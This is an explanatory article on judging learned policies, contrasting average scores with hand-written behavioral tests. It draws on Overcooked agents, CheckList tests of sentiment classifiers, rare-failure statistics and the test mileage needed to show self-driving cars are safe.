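# Hand-written behavioral tests and average scores as ways to judge learned policies

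## Learned policies and the two ways of judging them

A learned policy is a rule, produced by training rather than written by a programmer, that maps what a system observes to what it does. People judge such policies by two kinds of evidence. An aggregate score is an average over many trials, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. A suite of behavioral tests is a list of hand-picked situations, each with a description of acceptable behavior. The tester checks the policy's behavior against the list without looking inside the model.

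Three policies serve as examples from here on. A sentiment classifier reads a short text, say a customer's message to an airline, and labels it positive, negative or neutral. An agent in Overcooked, a video game about a shared kitchen, observes where the pots, the onions and the other cook are and picks its next move. A driverless car takes in camera images and other sensor readings and sets the steering, the brakes and the speed. (Most such cars mix learned components with hand-written code. Seen from outside, the mixture still maps observations to actions, so the same questions apply.)

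The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. The rule can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or stochastic, assigning each action a probability from which the agent draws. Language models fit this definition if the text they receive is the observation and their answer is the action. Engineers who train language models already call them policies. In NVIDIA's *key terminology*, a glossary for its training software, the usual name for the language model is "policy_model".

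### Reward, return and held-out data

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses a research version of Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Both players then receive 20 points, and nothing else earns points. These points are the reward, a number the environment gives after each step. A rollout, also called an episode or trajectory, is one run of the game from a starting state to the end, and its return is the total reward. A pair that serves four soups has a return of 80. Some researchers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, but the plain sum is enough here.

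Training tries to maximize the expected return, J(π) = E[R(τ)], which is the average of the return R(τ) over every rollout τ that could occur under the policy π, weighted by each rollout's probability. That probability depends on the actions the policy picks, but also on how often the starting state comes up and how the environment changes after each action. In a two-player game the partner counts as part of the environment, so an Overcooked agent's expected return is defined only for particular partners and starting positions.

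Nobody can run every possible rollout, so evaluators average a sample. In *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take in pictures as well as text, an Overcooked episode lasts at most 50 steps. The cooks earn 2 points for each onion put in the pot, 2 for fetching a dish and 2 for plating the soup. These add up to 10 points per soup, and delivering it earns another 10. The reported score averages ten episodes and is rescaled against the returns of random play and optimal play. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), the kitchen is a 5 × 5 grid. Bringing an onion to the pot earns 10 points, each move loses 0.2 and each collision loses 2. Each evaluation during training averages five rollouts of 128 steps. Both figures are mean rewards in "Overcooked", but they can't be meaningfully compared because the scoring rules and episode lengths differ.

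For a classifier, each text is a trial by itself. Developers divide their labelled examples, train the model on one part and set another part aside; the part set aside is the held-out data. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, give the formal version. The correctness of a model *h* is the probability that its label matches the true one on an input from the distribution of future data, D:

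E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

The developers can't test on future data, so they count correct labels on *m* held-out examples and divide by *m*. If the classifier gets 930 of 1,000 held-out messages right, its held-out accuracy is 93 percent. For the car, the comparable figure would be something like crashes per million miles.

### What software engineers mean by a test

Hand-written tests are much older than learned policies. O'Reilly's *Chapter 12. Unit Testing*, from a book on software engineering at Google, describes a unit test as a test of relatively narrow scope, such as a single class or method. Bender's *Testing Overview*, an earlier chapter of the same book, gives a very small example in which a test tells a calculator program to subtract 5 from 2 and fails unless the program returns −3. Hundreds or thousands of such tests make a test suite, which engineers rerun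 whenever the code changes.

Bender credits this habit with making releases of the server behind Google Search more reliable. At one point engineers had to roll back more than 80 percent of them because of bugs that affected users. A new rule then required tests with every change, and within a year emergency releases fell by half, even though the number of changes was at a record high. This is a company's account of its own success, with no comparison group, but it explains why people turned to tests when learned policies began to misbehave.

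Black-box testing examines what a system does "without peering into its internal structures or workings", according to *black box testing*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. A tester who types a wrong PIN into a cash machine and checks that no money comes out is doing black-box testing, even if she could read the machine's code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also call this "behavioral testing" and apply it to language models. One advantage is that a tester can compare models from different companies, including those available only through a paid interface.

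Every test needs what software engineers call an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behavior. If a program squares numbers, the oracle accepts output *o* for input *i* only when o = i². Most programs have no formula that simple, and when specifications and automatic checks can't settle whether an output is correct, a person has to judge it. The problem is severe for learned systems because people often build them to answer questions whose answers nobody has recorded.

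A metamorphic test compares outputs with each other, so it doesn't need the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, swapping start and destination must leave the distance unchanged, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug. *PSALM* (2025) uses the sine function, for which a test can check that sin(−x) equals −sin(x) without knowing the correct value of either. For the sentiment classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues swap one place name for another in a message and require the label to stay the same.

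However, such a test can pass even when both outputs are wrong. For example, a program that returns zero for every sine passes the symmetry test, and a classifier that labels every message "positive" passes the place-name test.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write out what a test of a policy amounts to. A test case *x* is a starting state. The tester runs the policy π from that state, records the rollout and applies a criterion TC to the record:

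O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), where 0 is a pass and 1 is a failure.

A behavioral test and a mean reward can both start from the same rollout. In a behavioral test, a person chooses the starting situation, and the evaluator records whether the policy passed. For a mean reward, the starting situation is sampled, and the evaluator averages the rollout's reward with the rewards from other rollouts.

### Where the analogy with code breaks down

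Chen and colleagues print a faulty route program with an error in one line, and they give the correct line next to it. A neural network has no such line because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, its decision logic comes from data through a training procedure. The fault may therefore lie in the data, the training program or the underlying software library. A network is also hard to split into parts that can be tested separately, so in researchers' unit tests for a policy, the "unit" is a situation or a skill, and the whole policy runs in every test.

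A tester of ordinary code can read that all negative inputs take the same branch and let one of them stand for the rest, but that inference is unsafe with a learned policy. Knott and colleagues found that the behavior of their Overcooked agents can vary significantly with details that should not matter, such as where the players stand or which objects lie on the counters. They wrote several versions of each test, with slightly different starting conditions, whereas conventional testers would write only one or two tests for each kind of situation.

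Bender describes tests that fail only some of the time as "flaky" and treats them as a drain on engineers' time. But when a policy is stochastic, intermittent failure may simply be how it behaves. Knott and colleagues therefore ran 50 rollouts on their unit tests and used the proportion of successes as the score, so even a hand-written test can involve an average. Betten and colleagues instead fixed the simulator's random numbers and made each policy take its most probable action every time. This makes a test repeatable, but the test then checks a deterministic version of a policy that might act at random in use.

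Training also involves chance, so two policies trained by the same method will typically behave differently. They start from different random parameters and encounter different states during training. A result for one policy is therefore weak evidence about the other, or about later versions of the same policy. Testing a policy in every possible state isn't feasible either, because any environment of interest has far too many.

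### The situations a policy meets in use

A distribution here is a set of possible situations together with how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution during training or testing and the distribution in use. It occurs, for example, when a classifier trained on film reviews is used on complaints about lost luggage, or when a self-driving car trained on dry roads drives on snow.

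Held-out data give little protection here because they usually come from the same source as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues note that they carry the same biases, so held-out accuracy may overstate real-world performance. Zhang and colleagues also warn that test data usually do not fully represent future data.

Knott and colleagues point out that deploying an agent changes the situations it encounters, a problem that careful sampling beforehand cannot remove. People who play with an Overcooked agent learn its habits and play differently. Trials with real people are of limited help because many odd situations are too rare to appear in a reasonably sized trial, but a large enough population of users will eventually encounter them.

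Hand-written tests can target those odd situations directly, but they don't reflect how often each situation occurs in use. Test writers pick situations because they are revealing, or because they happened to think of them, so passing nine tests out of ten does not imply that the policy succeeds nine times out of ten in use.

### Suites, benchmarks and automated search

Two other methods resemble a hand-written suite. One is the benchmark, a large, shared set of tasks, such as *VS-Bench*, on which researchers score many models, usually by an average. Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simplest kind of test to a small, focused dataset, and they generate many cases from one idea by filling sentence templates from word lists, so size alone does not distinguish a suite from a benchmark. Their tests form a suite because each batch of cases checks one stated expectation, for example that the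 classifier handles "not", and has its own failure rate, whereas benchmark items contribute to a total.

Varying an agent's partners doesn't turn an average score into a behavioral test suite either. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* took 60 agents, 30 from each of two training methods, and paired every one with every other in a 60 × 60 table, in both the training kitchen and a held-out one. This tests each agent with many partners besides its own copy, but it still measures only returns. The evaluation doesn't specify what an agent should do when, for example, its partner blocks the way.

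In an automated search, a program looks for situations in which a policy fails. The policy under test usually takes part in the search, so it is unclear whether other policies would fail in the same situations, according to Betten and colleagues. Some situations may also be impossible for any policy, in which case failing them is not a fault. Betten and colleagues therefore run each candidate situation through several policies. They keep it only if at least one policy passes, and rank it by the share that fail, so with five policies the hardest situation they can keep is one that four of them fail. This produces a reusable test suite whose situations no person picked, although a person still had to write the pass criterion.

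This approach works poorly in games with a partner, at least in its crude form. Knott and colleagues note that if the search can choose any behavior for the other cook in Overcooked, it can make that cook stand at the serving counter so that no soup is served. The resulting reward of zero is uninformative about the agent. Someone therefore has to decide which partners are reasonable, which is again a human judgment about what to test.

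Suppose an Overcooked agent has a mean return of 80 over a hundred rollouts and passes seven of ten hand-written tests. Which statements about its next game with a stranger follow from the mean return, which from the test results, and which from neither?

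## What an average score measures and what it hides

The agent's mean return of 80 is an estimate of its expected return J(π). If R₁, …, Rₙ are the returns of *n* independent rollouts, the estimate and its standard error are

Ĵ = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n and SE = s / √n,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how widely they scatter. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. If the returns have a standard deviation of 20, a hundred rollouts give a standard error of 2, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 84. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

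The mean return estimates, with a margin of error, the policy's long-run average score with partners like those in the hundred rollouts. It is little help in predicting the next game with an unfamiliar partner. A mean of 80 could come from four soups in every game, or from eight soups in half of the games and none in the other half.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same statistics for language models. When answers are either right or wrong, *s* is √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the share of right answers, so the score of the classifier with 930 correct labels out of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The standard error formula assumes independent trials. If a model answers each question several times, its answers to the same question tend to agree, so they provide less information than their number suggests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library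 for such comparisons, reports that standard errors that account for this agreement can be more than three times as large. In the public ranking it re-analyzes, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

With that margin attached, there is a strong case for the average. If the trials come from the same distribution as use, the estimate is unbiased, so a batch of rollouts may come out too high or too low but there is no systematic error. Each situation also counts as often as it occurs. Suppose the Overcooked agent loses 20 points when a doorway is blocked, which happens in one game out of fifty, and 5 points in every game because it handles dishes clumsily. The doorway lowers the mean by 0.4 and the dishes lower it by 5, so a developer who goes by the mean will fix the dishes first. A suite with one test for each problem would not show this difference.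 Evaluators can also rank any two policies on the same trials, however different they are inside. Even Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), who call for behavioral tests of AI agents in *Position*, credit competition on shared scores with much of the progress in machine learning and do not want to replace it.

An average score is enough to judge which policy is better if and only if the test trials resemble actual use, failures are frequent enough for the trials to include some, the reward covers everything that matters, and it is acceptable for gains in some rollouts to offset harms in others.

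### Trials that do not resemble use

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a policy to make a cat-sized, four-legged robot run as fast as possible. The training took place entirely in simulation. For comparison, they tuned a set of oscillators, which move the joints in a fixed rhythm without using sensors. Over ten simulated test episodes, the robot averaged 0.81 meters per second with the SAC policy and 0.55 with the oscillators. The real robot ran at 0.04 meters per second with the SAC policy and 0.36 with the oscillators.

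The standard errors in simulation were only 0.02 and 0.03, so more simulated episodes would have made the wrong ranking look more certain. The simulator included the springs in the robot's joints but not the dynamics of its motors, and the SAC policy sent rapid, jerky commands that did not carry over to the hardware.

Another average, taken over ten episodes on the real robot, did reveal the problem. This suggests sampling from the right distribution, which is good advice where it is possible. It was possible here because a slow robot does little harm. It is harder when trials are dangerous, or when people change their behavior once they know the policy, as the partners of an Overcooked agent do.

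### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly on each rollout, and an evaluator runs 1,000 rollouts. The chance that none of them fails badly is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, so more than a third of such evaluations would miss the failure.

Even when the failure turns up, it barely changes the average. If it occurs once in 1,000 rollouts and lowers that rollout's score by 100 points, it lowers the expected return by 100/1,000 = 0.1. With a standard deviation of 20, the standard error over 1,000 rollouts is 20/√1,000 ≈ 0.63, about six times as large. The evaluator would need 160,000 rollouts before a drop of 0.1 equaled two standard errors. Counting failures separately takes far fewer rollouts, since 3,000 give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The failure is therefore hard to detect partly because it is rare and partly because averaging mixes it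 with ordinary variation in scores.

An evaluator who sees no failures in *n* rollouts can still put a ceiling on the failure probability *p*. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. At 95 percent confidence, the ceiling is the value of *p* at which that chance is down to 5 percent, because a clean record would be even less likely with a larger *p*:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

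p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean rollouts, the ceiling on the policy's failure rate is about one in 333, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean rollouts. The rollouts must be independent and representative of use, and the policy must stay the same throughout. Because a person picks the situations in a hand-written suite, the rule gives no ceiling for it, however many tests the policy passes.

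Some learned policies fail far less often than once in 1,000 episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall, which is more than the number used for training.

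Their remedy keeps the average but changes the sampling. A second model learns from the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the agent and predicts which starting positions are dangerous. The evaluator runs more rollouts from those positions and then multiplies each result by a weight that undoes the oversampling:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the starting position *x* in use and q(x) its probability in the test. If a kind of start makes up 1 percent of use but half of the test, each failure from it counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. This method, importance sampling, leaves the estimate unbiased. When the aim was just to find one failure, the predictor reduced the median number of episodes from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated car.

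This is the best answer to the problem of rare failures, but the test must give some probability to every start from which the agent could fail, or the estimate will be too low without any warning. The reduction in trials also depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier versions' failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) suggests that failures are only partly predictable. With up to 100,000 generated test cases for each subject, it found blocks of failures that appeared across different training algorithms in the same environment, but it also found scattered failures outside any such pattern. Failures in blocks are easier to find for anyone with a good guess about where to look, including a person who writes tests by hand. Finding the scattered ones may require a very large number of trials.

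### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

Road deaths are rarer still, at 1.09 for every 100 million miles Americans drove in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is lower, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND.

They start with the most favorable case, a fleet that never kills anyone. Their formula is C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the confidence level, R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and *n* is the number of miles. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − p, where *p* is the chance of a death in one mile, this is the equation behind the rule of three, so *n* is about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

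That would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and a real fleet will have some fatal crashes. To show that a fleet with a true death rate λ is better than human drivers with rate H, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence at 95 percent. The second gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to show it. Without the second number, the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but the study would miss a real improvement half the time. Because the difference is squared, small improvements are impractical to detect. An improvement of 5 percent would require 215 billion miles.

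| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20 percent lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The average is therefore useless for measuring deaths before release. It can still measure crashes, because the same hundred cars could drive the necessary 65 million miles in three years. A thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in 15 months, but would still need 50 years to cover 11 billion.

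*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's calculation and similar ones rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It is also weak against the larger figures, because Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only for counts above 30, and a fleet that drove 5 billion miles at the assumed rate would have had about 43 deaths.

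A more serious difficulty is that the human death rate and the cars both change over time. The human rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock note that treating it as fixed makes their figures too low. Strictly speaking, every substantial software update to the cars restarts the count of test miles, unless someone can argue that the old miles still apply to the new version. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving needs support from other methods, including simulation and scenario tests.

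### Behavior that the reward leaves out

More trials do not help if the reward has no term for the thing that goes wrong. Cherep and colleagues put this formally. Let M be the score and φ some property of a policy that matters, such as its robustness or its strategy. If there are two policies with

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then M does not identify φ. A behavioral test, in their definition, adds a measurement B, taken from the record of the policy's actions, that differs whenever φ differs. That is a lot to ask of any real test, but it is a clear statement of the aim.

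In one invented example, two customer-service agents both earn a "satisfied" rating within five minutes. One asks questions and works out a solution, and the other immediately offers a full refund. An evaluator could tell them apart by making the complaints harder and seeing whether the conversations get longer.

Cherep and colleagues draw real examples from robotics. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) restricted policies that can apply any force within a range to the two extremes, full force in one direction or the other. They tested this with four learning algorithms on a set of simulated bodies, and the restricted policies generally earned about the same returns as the ordinary ones. On a physical robot, such abrupt switching can wear out or damage the hardware, but the returns don't reflect this.

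The example is less clear-cut than Cherep and colleagues suggest. Seyde and colleagues also found that the ordinary policies tended to go to the extremes on their own. The two kinds of policy performed about equally well with noisy, delayed and missing sensor signals, at least in simulation. So the equal returns mostly hid a flaw that both kinds of policy shared, and only to a lesser extent a difference between them.

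Raffin and colleagues' comparison of oscillators with policies trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, is a better example. Across five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks, the oscillators scored about as well as the PPO policies. When the researchers added noise to one sensor, or fixed its reading at a constant value, the PPO policies got worse and the oscillators were unaffected. Random pushes did disturb the oscillators, which cannot detect them. The SAC policies also deteriorated rapidly under the sensor faults, but they had scored higher than the oscillators without the faults, so they are not a case of equal returns.

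Raffin and colleagues still measured all of this with average scores, but they exposed the difference by breaking a sensor. They also trained SAC with noise on that sensor, and the new policy learned to ignore it, which suggests that the first policy had come to depend on a signal it did not need.

A passing score can also hide faults in language-model agents that use software tools. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades every run twice. The task's own evaluator checks the final state, and a second program checks the databases, the log of the agent's calls and its messages for seven kinds of failure. One of these is the unverified retry, in which an agent repeats a change to a database without checking whether the first attempt worked. If the first attempt failed, the retry does no harm and the run can pass, but the same habit will create a duplicate entry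 when the first attempt has worked.

Adding a missing factor to the reward can make a policy do worse on the original task. When Seyde and colleagues penalized large or sudden actions during training, movements became smoother, but a simulated four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward. In tasks where rewards were rare, some agents avoided the penalty by hardly exploring and ended up with a return of zero. An evaluator can avoid these problems by leaving training unchanged and reporting wear as a separate score.

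Cherep and colleagues answer that different policies can still share the same list of scores, and that nobody can turn a property into a score before identifying it. Both points are correct, but the second applies just as much to hand-written tests, since nobody writes a test for motor wear until they have thought of motor wear. Their stronger argument is that the way a policy gets its results is often the best guide to what it will do when conditions change. The four-legged robot supports this, because the jerky commands were visible in simulation before the real robot moved.

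### Dropping the worst runs or keeping them

In an average score, good rollouts can make up for bad ones. This is often reasonable, since a late soup in one game and an early soup in the next cancel out. It can also be reasonable when the harms are serious, as long as the reward includes a suitable penalty for them. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. With that penalty in the reward, the expected return is negative if the car causes more than one accident per 100 million miles. The mean is then the right criterion in principle, but the company can't estimate the mean with a practical amount of driving. Without such a penalty, a developer who maximizes the mean will prefer a risky policy to a steady one whenever the risky policy has a higher expected return, as *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) points out.

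Researchers have changed the average both to limit the influence of extreme runs and to focus on the worst ones. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the worst share of the runs, such as the worst quarter. For eight runs that score 0, 70, 78, 80, 82, 84, 90 and 160, the mean is 80.5, the interquartile mean is 81, and the CVaR for the worst quarter is 35, the mean of 0 and 70. If the worst run had scored −500 instead of 0, the mean would be 18 and the CVaR −215, but the interquartile mean would still be 81.

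Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean for comparing training algorithms. Each run trains a policy from scratch, which takes so much computation that researchers usually do only three to ten runs per task. A few extreme results can then dominate the mean. For example, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, two algorithms scored above 50 on a single Atari game. The median is too insensitive, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without affecting it. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and detects a given improvement with fewer runs than the median.

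Discarding the lowest-scoring quarter of runs makes sense when the question is which algorithm usually trains better policies, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular policy is safe to use, because the discarded runs may be the ones that matter. In the main case study of Agarwal and colleagues, each run's score is already an average over 100 episodes, so a single disastrous episode counts for little even before the trimming. They also offer the performance profile, a curve that keeps the bad runs visible by showing, for every score, the share of runs that exceeded it.

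Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare dropping runs with excluding rats from maze experiments. Scientists commonly exclude rats that perform badly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping runs, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution.

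CVaR comes from finance. For returns, *Return Capping* (2025) defines it, in the continuous case, as

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ VaR_α(R)],

where VaR_α, the value at risk, is the return that separates the worst share α of rollouts from the others. The value at risk alone marks where the bad cases begin but not how bad they get, a shortcoming that *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) gives as a reason for using CVaR. When the quantity is a cost, the worst share is the highest one.

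Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robots that collect a cost whenever they break a safety rule, with a budget of 25 per episode. They give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100. They then ran trained policies for 100 episodes each and averaged the costs of the ten worst. On a task called PointPush1, their own method had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. Since costs can't be negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the mean, so practically all of the cost fell in those ten episodes.

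However, the policies with the clearest gap between a safe mean and an unsafe tail were also bad at their tasks. The PointPush1 policies had a mean return of about zero. On another task, only one algorithm kept its mean cost within the budget, and it earned a return of 2.9. Three others earned about 25 but were over the budget even on average. A developer who looked at both mean return and mean cost would have rejected all of these policies without computing a tail. The experiments show that the mean can hide a bad tail, but not that it often does so in policies anyone would want to use.

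CVaR also needs enough data. Tetteh and Fleming compute each estimate from ten episodes, which will usually not include a failure that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts. In the earlier example, such a failure reduces a rollout's return by 100 points. If the other returns follow a bell curve, this lowers the average of the worst tenth by about 0.7 points, compared with 0.1 for the overall average. But the standard error of the worst-tenth average over 1,000 rollouts is more than 1 point, so the drop would still be too small to distinguish from noise.

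## Tests of one skill at a time in language models

CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) is a method for writing behavioral tests for language models one skill at a time. The tester draws up a grid in which each row is a capability, such as handling negation, and each column is a type of test. For each cell, the tester considers what the capability would mean for the task at hand and, where the combination makes sense, writes one or more tests.

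"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" suggests ten capabilities as a starting point for tests: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events in time, negation, coreference (working out whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The list applies to many tasks. A vocabulary test can check whether a sentiment classifier treats "extraordinary" as praise, or whether a program that detects duplicate questions can distinguish "Is John a teacher?" from "Is John an accredited teacher?" Practitioners who worked from the list found more bugs than those who did not.

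The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of short, simple inputs, each with its correct label. It is the closest relative of a unit test. "This was a good flight" must come out positive.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not matter, such as a typo or a different place name, and requires the label to stay the same.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a message to an airline, the sentiment must not become more positive.

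Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on real, unlabelled tweets to airlines. To ignore small changes, they counted an invariance test as failed only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1.

Directional tests have a weakness when the output is a probability. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) reports that a sentiment classifier had an average confidence of 0.97 on the CheckList tests. One of these tests puts "I used to think" in front of a statement and requires that the classifier not become more confident. A classifier that is already almost certain can hardly fail this test. Confidence is also a poor measure of strength of feeling, since a classifier can be as confident that "good" is positive as that "excellent" is.

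### One negation test, from template to failure rate

Take the cell for negation and minimum functionality. The tester begins with a sentence that any sentiment classifier ought to get right, "I didn't love the food", and turns the parts that could vary into slots:

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

She then writes a list for each slot. In a small version, the negations are "didn't" and "can't say I", the positive verbs are "love" and "like", and the things are "food", "flight" and "service". A program makes every combination of one entry from each list, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All twelve are negative, so she only has to state the correct label once. To lengthen the lists, she can have a language model fill the gap in a sentence such as "I really ___ the flight". It produces words such as "enjoyed", "loved"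 and "regret", which she sorts by hand into positive and negative.

The failure rate is the fraction of sentences that the classifier labels wrongly. If the classifier always handles "didn't" correctly and never handles "can't say I", it fails 6 of 12 sentences, or 50 percent. Testers use templates mainly to catch failures like these, which a tester who thought only of "didn't" would have missed. With Ribeiro and colleagues' own lists, Google's commercial classifier failed 76.4 percent of the sentences from this template.

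The exact failure rate depends on the lists. With five phrases like "can't say I" and one "didn't", the same classifier would fail five sixths of the sentences, or 83 percent. A high failure rate is still good evidence of a pattern of errors, and the failed sentences show which words trigger it.

### Accurate models that misread "not"

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. They also tested versions of two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on sentences from movie reviews. All of these models are now obsolete, but the results are still the clearest published comparison of good average scores with tests of single skills.

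On held-out review sentences, BERT had an accuracy of 92.7 percent and RoBERTa 94.8 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues also computed the accuracy on just the sentences that contain negation, which made up 18 percent of the set. BERT got 91.5 percent of these right and RoBERTa 93.9 percent. The full set has 872 sentences, so about 157 contain negation, and the accuracy on those has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The slight drop could easily be chance, so these figures would give a developer no reason to look further.

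The templates gave a different picture. These are the failure rates in percent:

| Example sentence | Accepted labels | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive, neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive, neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
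| "This aircraft is not private." | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

BERT was right about 91.5 percent of real sentences with negation but wrong about 84.8 percent of sentences like the one about the plane, probably because real reviews contain other clues. A reviewer who writes that a film is not funny will often also call it dull, so a model can get the label right without working out what "not" applies to. Sentences made from a template lack these other clues. BERT's results fit this explanation, since it did fairly well when "not" stood next to the adjective and badly when the negation came at the end of the sentence.

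RoBERTa did much better on the sentences about expecting an awful plane, failing 7.2 percent of the time, though its accuracy was only 2.1 points higher than BERT's. The contrast is even sharper for spotting duplicate questions, where the two models had accuracies of 91.1 and 91.3 percent. One test pairs a question about someone's life before becoming an agent with the same question about her life afterwards. BERT called every such pair duplicates, and RoBERTa never did. Cherep and colleagues describe this situation, in which two policies have practically the same score but behave differently.

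A template can also isolate the cause of an error, because the tester can change one word and leave everything else alone. Ribeiro and colleagues tested another version of BERT, one that answers questions about a short passage. They gave it texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly named the man 89.1 percent of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly named the woman 3.2 percent of the time when the doctor was a man. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and it wrongly named the man 4.0 percent of the time and the woman 60.5 percent. So the model was following a stereotype about the job and largely disregarding "not". Its score of 93.2 out of 100 on the usual benchmark did not show this.

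### A label the model never learned

The results for sentences like the one about the private aircraft are harder to interpret. BERT failed 98.4 percent of them and RoBERTa 95.4 percent, each model's worst result on negation. But both models were trained on movie reviews labeled only positive or negative, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability for "positive" lay between 1/3 and 2/3. A model with an average confidence of 0.97 will rarely give a probability in that range, regardless of how it handles the word "not".

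Neutral sentences without negation, such as "The company is Australian", help separate the two explanations. BERT failed 94.6 percent of these and Amazon's classifier failed 4.8 percent. On the negated sentences, the failure rates were 98.4 and 74.2 percent, so negation added about 4 points for BERT and 69 for Amazon. These differences are rough because the two templates use different sentences, but they strongly suggest that BERT failed the negation test mainly because it lacked a neutral label, while Amazon's classifier had trouble with negation itself.

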